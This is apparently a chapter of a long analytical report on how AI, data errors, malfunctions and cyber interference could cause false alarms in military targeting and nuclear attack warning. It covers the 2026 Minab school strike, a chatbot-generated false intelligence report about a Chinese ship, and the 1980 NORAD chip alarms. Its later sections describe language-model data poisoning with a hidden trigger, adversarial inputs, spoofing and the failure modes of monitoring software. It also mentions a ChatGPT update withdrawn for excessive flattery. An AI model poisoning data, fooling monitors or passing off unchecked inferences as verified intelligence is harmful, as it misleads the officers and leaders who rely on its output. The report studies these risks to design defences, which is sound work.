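On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American investigation had found the United States responsible. The intended target was a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

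Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put the total at 175 or more, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Airwars (2026), which assesses reports of civilian harm, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment updated in October. A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

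Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in a single compound, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by Xinhua, China's state news agency (袁 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*). By 2016 a fence divided the site and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025, two months before the strike, people were apparently playing in the schoolyard. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017, so the public had access to better information than was in the American target file.

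There were at least two chances to correct the file. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not exchange the information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation.

The other chance came just before the war. Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to 袁's summary of CNN's sources. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the entries for direct threats to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were not updated, and some contained information that was ten years old. Senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings, for reasons of "expediency",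 according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources. Connecting the systems might have got the analyst's note to the right people, but it would not have stopped commanders from overriding the warnings they did receive.

### Whether AI played a part

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the many people who immediately blamed AI for the strike were wrong. The military was using AI at the time, though. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day as part of the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence software.

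In September, Bloomberg's investigation reopened the question. Erfan's summary of it, in an openly partisan newsletter, lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts, although the headline blames AI. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, two months later, former officials maintained that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that people may be unable to keep up with them.

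These positions can be reconciled. The error was in the file years before the war, and there seems to be no evidence that AI put it there, but AI may have made people less likely to notice it. By O'Connor's figures, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If 1% of the entries behind those strikes were badly out of date, that would mean about 10 wrong targets on the first day and 130 in the month. A slower campaign with the same files would have the same error rate, but it would hit fewer wrong targets before anyone found the problem, and analysts would have more time to examine each target.

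Records showing whether Maven proposed the school as a target, and whether its users saw the database warnings, could settle the matter. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* on efforts in Congress to make the findings public. The Pentagon still had not released them when Bloomberg published in September.

### What carries over to attack warning

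Minab was a targeting error, not a false alarm about an attack on the United States, but warning software also depends on files. These include the locations of missile bases, the orbits of known satellites and debris, and the heat signatures of different missiles. If a file still listed a closed missile base as active, a program might treat a fire there as more likely to be a launch than the same fire elsewhere. The program might also dismiss a real launch from a new base that was missing from the file.

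Officers judging a missile alarm may also act as the commanders did. The commanders were warned that their data was old but went ahead because time was short, and the officers would have far less time.

An old file had much more influence at Minab than it normally would in a warning centre, because a fixed target can be struck based on its file alone. A missile alarm normally starts with a live signal, which a second kind of sensor can contradict. Old data is therefore more likely to make a weak signal look stronger than to create an alarm on its own.

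### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and nuclear-news (2026) reprinted the full text. Two of their four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

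The mistake began with a real document. An analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, which came from the special operations command for the Pacific. The chatbot combined secret intercepted communications with publicly available information and produced a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

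That last phrase is one anonymous person's judgement, and boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The military did not respond to its questions. The account of how the error spread is still specific enough to be useful.

At each step, the claim became more convincing while the evidence for it stayed the same. The manifest reporting described some cargo, and the chatbot made an inference about it. An analyst reading that inference in a chat window could at least see that it came from a chatbot. The finished report presented it in the format that officers associate with trained analysts and checked sources, and nothing about the format showed them that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The mixture of secret and public material could also have looked like two sources agreeing,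 although the chatbot had connected them.

Like the KGB's unsourced reports, such a format can make one source look like several, and generative AI can easily produce many well-written versions of a single claim. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, then reads a report that would be ten times more likely to appear if the ship were carrying them than if it were not. The officer's estimate should rise to about 9%. If the officer reads the same claim in three such reports and mistakes them for independent evidence, the estimate will rise to about 91%.

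The same thing can happen without a person in the middle. If the false report goes into a database, another chatbot may later retrieve it and cite it as confirmation of the first chatbot's guess.

A false report of this kind could change how officers interpret a radar screen, even though it would not appear there itself. An AI-written report that a country was loading warheads onto its submarines could lead officers to think an alarm was more likely to be real than they would on a calm day. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD counted strategic intelligence as one of the two sources needed for a high-confidence warning. Under such a rule, the danger would be greater, because one false report and one sensor error would be enough to produce that warning.

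One of Lillis and Cohen's sources said that other errors like the ship incident had occurred in the intelligence agencies since these tools spread. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, and there is no common standard for checking what the tools produce. Some older officials thought that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to work fast, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically.

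### Keeping a record of where data came from

The general remedy is to record where each piece of data came from and keep that record attached to the data. For a database entry, the record would include when somebody last observed the site, with which sensor, and who has changed the entry since. For a sensor track, it would include which satellite or radar produced the track and which programs have processed it. An officer could then see, for example, that three reports all came from the same image.

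Minab shows that a date or a warning label isn't enough if people can ignore it. A stricter system would block an expired target entry until a named person had checked it. That rule is sensible for choosing targets, where it would usually just delay a strike, but an attack warning program that withheld launch reports because its file on the launch site was old could miss a real attack. The warning program should instead report the launch, show the age of the file and give the file less weight.

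AI could be useful for checking old files. The fence and the new entrance at Minab had been visible from space for about ten years. Software that compared new satellite images with the stored description of each site could have put the school near the top of a list for analysts to review. It would flag many sites wrongly, but each mistake would only take up some of an analyst's time.

People who use the data also need to know when someone finds an error in it. After Minab, the military did not order the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that an independent investigation had to replace the usual review.

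The best protection against simulated data being mistaken for real data is a separate test system like the one NORAD built. But some exercises have to use the live system, because staff need to practise on the equipment they would use in a war. In those exercises, every simulated message should carry a mark that software can read, and fusion software should not merge marked data with live data. However, an enemy who could attach the mark to real data might be able to hide an attack. And if the software treats marked messages differently, the exercise no longer tests exactly what would happen in a war.

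Marking individual claims as AI-generated would be more useful than labelling a whole report "AI-assisted". Once most analysts use AI to tidy up their prose, that label will be on nearly every report, and readers will stop noticing it. The report on the Chinese ship could have separated the manifest reporting from the chatbot's inferences, linked each to its source, and recorded whether a person had checked the inferences. Officers could then have seen that the most important sentence in the report was based only on a chatbot's answer.

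People can also go back to the raw sources, which is how officials exposed both the simulated attack and the false report about the ship. But this takes time. If an analyst needs two hours to recheck one target properly, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour day.

In attack warning, the time available is much shorter. The conference of November 1979 took almost six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack, about a fifth of the flight time of an intercontinental missile. But the display showed missiles from submarines, and if those had needed only ten minutes to arrive, a president would have had about four minutes left. Officials were that fast only because they already had the direct feeds in front of them. Checks on old files, test connections and AI-written reports need to happen before an alarm, since there will be almost no time for them once one has started.

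## Malfunction in hardware, software and communications

A malfunction occurs when part of a system stops doing what its engineers built it to do. A broken chip, a frozen program and a radio link that garbles numbers are all malfunctions. The Soviet satellite software of 1983 doesn't count as one, because it seems to have run as written. NORAD's display of November 1979 doesn't count either, because it correctly showed the simulated attack it received. Replacing a broken part can fix a malfunction, but reinstalling a biased program won't remove its bias, and new equipment won't correct an out-of-date file.

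Malfunctions had caused serious alarms before 1980. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, which ended seven minutes later when NORAD found a computer error in one of its radar systems. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because this radar came near the end of the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have detected real missiles first.

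The best-documented cases came two years later, when one faulty part produced three false attacks in ten days.

### A test message one digit away from an attack

NORAD sent its analysis to the other command posts over dedicated circuits, which it checked by continuously transmitting a test message. The test message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles. A minicomputer put each message together after the main computers had analysed the sensor data. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in this minicomputer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different spaces and on the lines to different posts.

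*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) points out that these messages had none of the standard protection against errors. Usually, the sender calculates a short check number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two numbers differ. NORAD added such a check after the alarms, but it works only if the number is calculated before the message reaches the part that might fail. If the minicomputer had calculated the number after the chip inserted the 2s, the number would have matched the false message.

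NORAD's staff couldn't see the false missile counts because data reached NORAD's own screen by another route, as Harold Brown explained to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

### From 28 May to 6 June 1980

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate centre in Maryland | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles for six seconds | None | 9,000 missiles, about as briefly | None |
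| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 intercontinental missiles | 200 submarine missiles; then, apparently, 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 intercontinental missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles | None |

The false counts of 28 May disappeared so quickly that nobody alerted any forces, although NORAD began a technical investigation.

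At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, the number had risen sharply. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first warning, the duty controller had ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Borning puts the number of B-52 crews at about 100. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft.

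Six minutes after the first false display, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes later, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference. During the conference, 220 missiles appeared on screen as having already landed.

The officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident, but a conference at that level automatically triggered further steps. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off, which Hart and Goldwater say happened after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. According to a Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on, the president's own flying command post had taxied into position for take-off before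 a watch officer told it to hold. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

Nobody yet knew the cause. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the Defense Department was so disturbed by unexplained aspects of this alarm and earlier ones that it had ordered a major review. In the meantime, the command posts opened a permanent telephone line so they could quickly tell each other to ignore a false display. NORAD also installed software to catch a repeat of the error. It then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration and ran them, hoping the fault would recur.

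The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The new software failed to stop the false messages, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a timeline written for NORAD, records that the missile display conference lasted two minutes but the false counts continued for about ten more. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

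The rerun helped NORAD find the fault, but it used equipment that was still sending messages to the other command posts. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. NORAD's separate test facility, begun after the simulated attack of 1979, did not open until September.

Official sources disagree about whether the alarm of 6 June led to a threat assessment conference. GAO's 1981 review lists it among those that did, but Hart and Goldwater's list leaves it out. Brown and Budura mention only a missile display conference, and a White House memo written on 6 June says the alarm stayed below the higher level. GAO is probably wrong, because the three documents that directly contradict it were all written within seven weeks of the alarm.

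The chip is the best explanation for the false counts, but it doesn't fully account for them. In the usual binary codes for digits, a single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2, which would explain counts such as 200 and 2,020. The 9 in 9,000 and the 6 shown at the Pentagon would each need two wrong bits. Investigators found tarnish on the chip's pins, but four separate analyses ruled it out as the cause. In a July memo, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

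### Three clues and four fixes

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the attack was false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed widely between command posts.

They also describe four significant changes made afterwards, each of which applies a principle that would be useful in other systems:

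1. New programs traced each message through its preparation to confirm that what went out matched what went in. The principle is to check the final output, because a correct analysis can still become a false message.
2. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. People responsible for a message should be able to see what its recipients see.
3. The test message got a new format that reported only the state of the circuits, and any message containing missile counts now set off an alert at NORAD. A routine message should never be one small error away from an attack warning.
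4. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Even a precaution should normally depend on more than one source.

None of these changes needed a more reliable chip. GAO likewise attributed the alarms partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

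### Whether the clues would survive AI

There is no public record of AI software handling a malfunction like this in a missile-warning centre, so the software's effect on the three clues can only be inferred.

In 1980, sensor readings showing no missiles appeared on the same boards as NORAD's computer output. Brown told Carter that this was why duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Fusion software could remove this clue if it showed only a merged result. A crude program that averaged a false count of 200 missiles with two sensor readings of zero would report 67, which matches none of the inputs. Good fusion software would reject the 200 as an outlier, but it should still report the rejected count to officers because it is evidence of a fault.

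The software also has to distinguish a working sensor that detects nothing from one that has stopped reporting. The first is evidence against an attack, whereas the second might have a broken cable. Software designed to keep running when a sensor stops reporting could easily treat both as missing data and rely on the rest.

Ordinary software could be better than people at spotting an illogical pattern. A few fixed rules would have cast doubt on the displays of 3 June, since 200 missiles in flight can't vanish for several minutes and 220 warheads can't land without an explosion.

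A language model asked to summarise the same displays might make them more convincing. Hart and Goldwater expected a real attack to appear as submarine missiles first and intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and Strategic Air Command's screen happened to show them in that order. A summary could truthfully report that some 200 submarine missiles appeared on the screen, followed six minutes later by about 2,000 intercontinental missiles. It would sound like a real attack because it would leave out the interval when the screen was clear and the fact that NORAD's screen showed nothing. In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistaken inference became a convincing intelligence report in much the same way. Officers would need the original sequence of numbers next to the summary to see the clue.

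**Disagreeing displays.** If one AI system supplies the displays at every command post, they will agree even when they are wrong, as they did in November 1979. Brown's temporary repair had the same weakness. He told Carter that the backup computer would give all the command posts the same information. This is normally an advantage, but it would also have made a new fault harder to notice.

If each post runs its own software, a disagreement between posts can reveal a fault, but only if they rarely disagree when everything is working. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved only about half of the differences. There were about seven missile display conferences a day in 1979–80. If two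 posts' programs had disagreed on 5% of them without any fault, staff would have seen a disagreement about every three days and would probably have learned to ignore them. Language models add to this problem because they usually choose their words with some randomness, so two posts could receive different summaries of the same data.

### Failures without an error message

Borning warned in 1987 that fusion software would typically give no sign when it had passed the limits of its abilities. A trained classifier also typically gives no sign when a failing sensor sends it wrong readings. Operators can miss these failures more easily than a crash.

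The program described earlier tells clouds (average brightness 2) from missiles (average 4) by brightness alone. With its cut-off at 3, it gets 16% of each wrong. If the sensor begins to read 20% too high, the program will mistake 31% of clouds for missiles, and operators will probably notice. If the sensor instead reads 20% too low, the program will miss 40% of missiles, but the fault would look like an improvement to operators because only 4% of clouds would cause false reports.

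Commercial AI has already had silent failures. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems running its Claude models had made their answers worse, on and off, over several weeks. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because the models often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Millions of chatbot users could complain about odd answers, but a warning program might have only a few dozen operators.

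An update can also change a program's behaviour in ways its makers don't notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering, although most test results before its release had looked good. Retraining can alter a model's answers on cases unrelated to the reason for the update. If an old and a new classifier each get 1% of tracks wrong, but not the same tracks, they will disagree on 2% of them. American warning staff handled 6,500 potential missile events a month, and at that volume the two equally accurate versions would disagree on 130 events a month. Engineers can find these cases by running the new version alongside the old one and examining every disagreement before officers see the new version's output.

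A test may also miss an intermittent fault because it doesn't last long enough. The 1980 fault appeared three times in ten days. If such a fault appears at random once every four days on average, a 24-hour test has a 78% chance of missing it, and engineers would have to run the test for 12 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume that the fault behaves the same way on the test bench as in service, but one of Anthropic's three faults came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. It therefore helps to record everything a warning program receives, along with its version and settings, so that engineers can replay the exact moment of failure.

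### What government auditors have found

Auditors have found similar problems with American warning software for decades. In the 1970s, eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work on NORAD's computer system, and GAO blamed this fragmented management for much of the system's delay. Bowsher, who headed GAO, reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring and that replacement computers promised for 1987 would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest. He also reported that when the mains electricity failed at NORAD's headquarters, the warning computers usually had no power for five or six minutes, until a second source came on. An uninterruptible supply was due to be finished that November.

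GAO reviewed the new low-orbit satellites in January 2026 and found that the hardest problems were in software and in making the parts work together. The first demonstration satellites were launched without the software for onboard processing of missile data. Engineers uploaded it to one satellite in March 2025, nearly two years after launch. By then, contractors had already ordered materials for later satellites and could apply few of the lessons. The Space Development Agency also launched the first operational satellites in September 2025 before it had finished testing the ground system, and accepted that some defects might appear only in orbit.

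Five ground systems, each delivered under a different satellite contract, must connect to one central system. Representatives of General Dynamics, which is building the central system, compared the problem to railway tracks that don't line up. The company had planned to reuse existing software, but the software was outdated and did not meet military cybersecurity rules. Its estimate for that part of the work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. The agency added a fusion application for missile tracks to the contract only after awarding it.

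Defence officials told GAO that detecting targets against a cluttered background was the most uncertain part of the tracking satellites' work. Several contractors use the same supplier for the infrared sensor and the program that filters out clutter. They can learn from each other's tests, but a flaw in that program could affect several companies' satellites at once.

GAO's review does not report that any of these problems caused a false alarm, but it shows that engineers will have to find many of the faults while the satellites are in use. The agency has learned from some of this, and in April 2025 it announced a contract for a separate company to manage integration of its next group of satellites.

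### Using AI to find a failing sensor

AI may be more useful for detecting malfunctions than for detecting attacks, because every satellite and radar produces a continuous record of normal operation. A model trained on this record can predict what a sensor should read, given its temperature, its age, the time of day and what neighbouring sensors detect. It can then flag the sensor when the actual readings drift from the prediction.

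The sensor that reads 20% too low would be easy to catch this way, because the average brightness of clouds would fall from 2 to 1.6. With 100 clouds a day, chance alone would move the daily average by only about 0.1, so the monitoring program could flag the problem after one day, without a missed missile to reveal it. Comparing the positions that two satellites report for the same forest fire can provide a similar check, since they should agree.

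A monitor could also have drawn attention to the six-second event on 28 May 1980. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year. Even without machine learning, software that logged every message and compared it with the sensor data would have recorded the missile counts as impossible six days before the bomber crews first started their engines.

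The monitor itself can fail, so it should run on separate equipment from the system it watches. It can also misclassify a real attack as a fault, because a sensor that suddenly reports hundreds of missiles is behaving in a statistically abnormal way. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the false data well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that came just afterwards. A monitor that automatically switched off suspect sensors would make that situation more dangerous. It would be safer to leave the readings on the screen, mark them as doubtful and show the officer which other sensors disagree.

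## Cyber interference and faked signals

In June 1980 a faulty chip caused NORAD to send messages showing missiles that did not exist. An intruder might try to cause the same error deliberately. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, considered this plausible but knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. There still seems to be no public case of a hacker causing a nuclear false alarm, so the evidence for this risk comes from attacks on other systems, security tests, war games and argument.

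An intruder could insert a false attack into the warning data, hide a real one, or blind a sensor so that it reports nothing. Officers might also discover an intrusion that has changed nothing and fear its purpose. A blinded sensor or a discovered intrusion can set off an alarm even though nobody has faked an attack.

### Four effects on a warning system

In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, but a live webcam showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Somebody had put false position reports into the data. Ship-tracking messages carry no proof of who sent them, so they are much easier to fake than missile-warning data. Checking the data against the webcam exposed the fake, just as checking a satellite report against radar can show that the report is false.

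Stuxnet is the best-known example of a cyberattack that used faked signals to hide itself. The United States and Israel reportedly built the virus to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how it also gave the plant's operators falsely reassuring readings. In an early-warning system, this technique would hide a real attack rather than cause a false alarm, but officers who know it is possible may stop trusting a screen that shows no attack.

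Losing a system can be evidence of an attack, but equipment also fails by itself. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disabled satellite modems across Europe, including some that Ukraine's military used. In 2010, a hardware fault cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes.

Suppose ordinary faults black out a warning satellite on 1% of days, and half of attacks would begin by blinding it. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on a calm day, a blackout that day has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being part of an attack. On a crisis day with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, the same blackout has about a 1 in 3 chance.

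In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it found that someone had broken into its military networks. Acton quotes the White House official Richard Clarke, who said that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton points out that a false suspicion of a cyberattack, unlike a false missile alarm, has no obvious end. A good cyberattack might leave no trace, so a government could even conclude that it was under attack without any sign of one, because it believed its opponent was very skilled.

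### Spoofing, poisoning and crafted inputs

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or network false signals that look genuine. The intruder has to know what genuine signals look like and have a way to get false ones into the system. Faking a missile attack at the sensors would be very hard, because the infrared and radar data would have to agree on where each missile was and how it was moving.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that intruders would achieve little by manipulating one or a few sensors, because software that compares many sensors can discard the odd readings. Schneider is much more worried about the centres that process the data from all the sensors. False data inserted there could change the whole picture, and even a small manipulation could make operators distrust everything on their screens. The shared computers had the same weakness in 1979 and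 1980.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. An attacker needs access to the training data, or to a company that supplies it, but does not need to be in the live system when the damage appears. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and chatbots learn largely from public web pages, which are easier to tamper with than military recordings. Even so, the result means that developers can't rely on the size of a training set for protection.

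A crafted input is a signal altered to mislead a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice. The intruder needs to know a lot about the model, or have a similar one to test on, and must control something the sensor observes. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches after small changes to the pictures, and suggests that warning software could make equally strange mistakes.

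Many of these experiments alter files. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Peng and colleagues caused recognition programs to misidentify military vehicles by editing stored radar images to imitate extra radar reflections. They did not test this by flying a radar over a vehicle fitted with reflectors. A researcher who edits a file controls exactly what the program receives, but distance, weather and viewing angle all change what reaches a real sensor.

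Fewer tests have used physical objects, but some have fooled the software. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on or near cars and photographed the cars from above (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2022). The patterns made a detection program much worse at finding the cars.

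This is good evidence that crafted inputs can work outside a computer, but weak evidence that they could cause a nuclear false alarm. Du and colleagues hid real cars, which is more like hiding a missile than faking one. Their cameras were also far closer to the target than a satellite 22,000 miles up would be. There seems to be no published test of a crafted input on a missile-warning classifier. Even an input that could fool the classifier would need a heat source bright enough for the satellite to detect, and the radars would still find no missile.

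### Who would gain from faking an attack

A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake a missile attack on a rival, because the rival might respond with a real one. It would gain more from hiding a real attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer likewise think a faked warning would most plausibly come from a non-state group or a third country, and that a state would be more likely to disrupt warning systems to mask an attack.

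A state might gain from false alarms in a rival's warning system if they happened so often that officers stopped believing the system and dismissed a real attack. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists "decision paralysis" alongside escalation as a possible result of poisoned data. But a state that caused false alarms for this purpose would risk its rival acting on one of them.

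An outsider might try to make two rivals destroy each other, which the Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* describes as a catalytic attack. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, also includes this among the risks in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021). He gives the example of terrorists who stage a cyber operation to provoke nuclear use.

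Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, raises several good objections to the idea that an attacker could start a nuclear war by faking signs of an attack. Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence, and Lindsay expects a working nuclear command system to be even harder to penetrate. Non-state groups are therefore unlikely to have much ability to do it. Few states could do it either, so the list of suspects would be short. The plan also requires a victim gullible and impulsive enough to strike back before checking, and an attacker who expects to benefit from a nuclear war.

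Lindsay wrote before AI became good at finding software flaws. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says AI is making attacks "way easier" to launch. This weakens the argument that outsiders lack the skill to fake signals, but they would still need detailed knowledge of secret networks and would have to make the faked signals match across different kinds of sensor.

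A convincing fake of a mass attack therefore remains unlikely. It would be much easier to provoke fear by leaving malware for somebody to find, because the malware would not have to work. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that even a false claim to have planted malware could have the same effect if people believed it.

Acton thinks a third party is more likely to cause a crisis by accident than on purpose. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If the United States found Chinese spyware during a confrontation with Russia, it might have to act before it knew whose spyware it was. This kind of mistake could happen even if no one wanted a war. Acton dismisses as "clearly absurd" the Cold War fear that China would secretly fire missiles to start a war between the superpowers.

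### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Lin's main argument is that spying and sabotage both start with breaking into a network, and the victim can't tell from the break-in which the intruder intends. In an interview with Kuo (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin said that American leaders who found an intruder in their nuclear command system during a crisis might "jump to a worst-case assessment".

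The intruder may have a defensive motive. In one of Lin's scenarios, Russia or China breaks in during a crisis to check that the United States is not preparing to use nuclear weapons. The Americans discover the intrusion and conclude that somebody is trying to disable their nuclear forces.

Another scenario involves disabling a network for a conventional purpose. American warning satellites can also detect the shorter-range missiles used in a regional war, and so help missile defences to intercept them. China or North Korea might interfere with the satellites to get its conventional missiles through. American leaders could fear that it was clearing the way for a nuclear attack. (Physical strikes on warning radars raise a similar problem.)

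Acton adds that working out what malware does takes time, perhaps more than leaders have. Even if analysts established that it could only spy, the intruder could use the same security hole to bring in more harmful malware. The discovery would also prove that some defences had failed. China and Russia might then fear losing their ability to retaliate. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but in 2018 its published policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

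Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which spread indiscriminately across the internet, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. Acton worries that malware meant for a conventional military network could reach a nuclear one in the same way, and that the victim would mistake it for a deliberate attack.

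Three Russian experts quoted by Acton, including a former general in the force that runs Russia's land-based missiles, argued that Russia's nuclear command systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack because they are isolated and well protected. However, they said that radio links to satellites, especially warning satellites, are more vulnerable. Nuclear command systems may also not be fully isolated, because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these can connect the nuclear and conventional command systems.

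Another reply is that people have usually reacted calmly to cyber operations. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players and found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. Schneider's 2026 review reports little sign of escalation in studies of real cyber operations, in other war games or in surveys. Lindsay adds that leaders who learn that their command system is compromised might back down, because they now know they are weaker than they thought.

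These findings suggest that discovering an intruder would not usually lead to war. But players in a game don't face real missiles, and there is no public case of a state finding an intruder in its nuclear warning network during a war with another nuclear power. Lin and Acton have shown how such a mistake could happen, but nobody has good evidence of how often it would.

Acton's most practical proposal is to let only a head of state or government approve cyber operations against another country's nuclear systems. This might reduce the number of intrusions that could be misinterpreted, but it would not help the victim interpret one.

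### Faked video and imagery

Fakes that never pass through a warning system can still affect how leaders respond to its warnings. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear destruction. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. That fake was only text on an obscure website, but during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian media reported it as real.

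Neither fake came close to causing a nuclear alarm, but a fake could make a later alarm seem more credible. The same alarm is far more likely to be real in a severe crisis than on a calm day. A faked video of missile crews preparing to fire could convince a leader that such a crisis had begun, and the leader could then mistake a sensor error for a real attack.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) warns that people might use social media to spread fear of a nuclear attack, or to push individual commanders towards ordering one. Pressure on a commander is unlikely to lead to a launch order by itself, but public panic could make it harder for leaders to wait for more evidence.

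Convincing fakes can also make people doubt genuine messages. Tamburrini worries that fakes will erode the credibility of nuclear-armed states' leaders. If a president appeared on video to explain that a launch had been an accident, the other side might waste several minutes deciding whether the video was real. Governments should therefore agree in advance on a secure channel for such messages.

### The outages of November 2026

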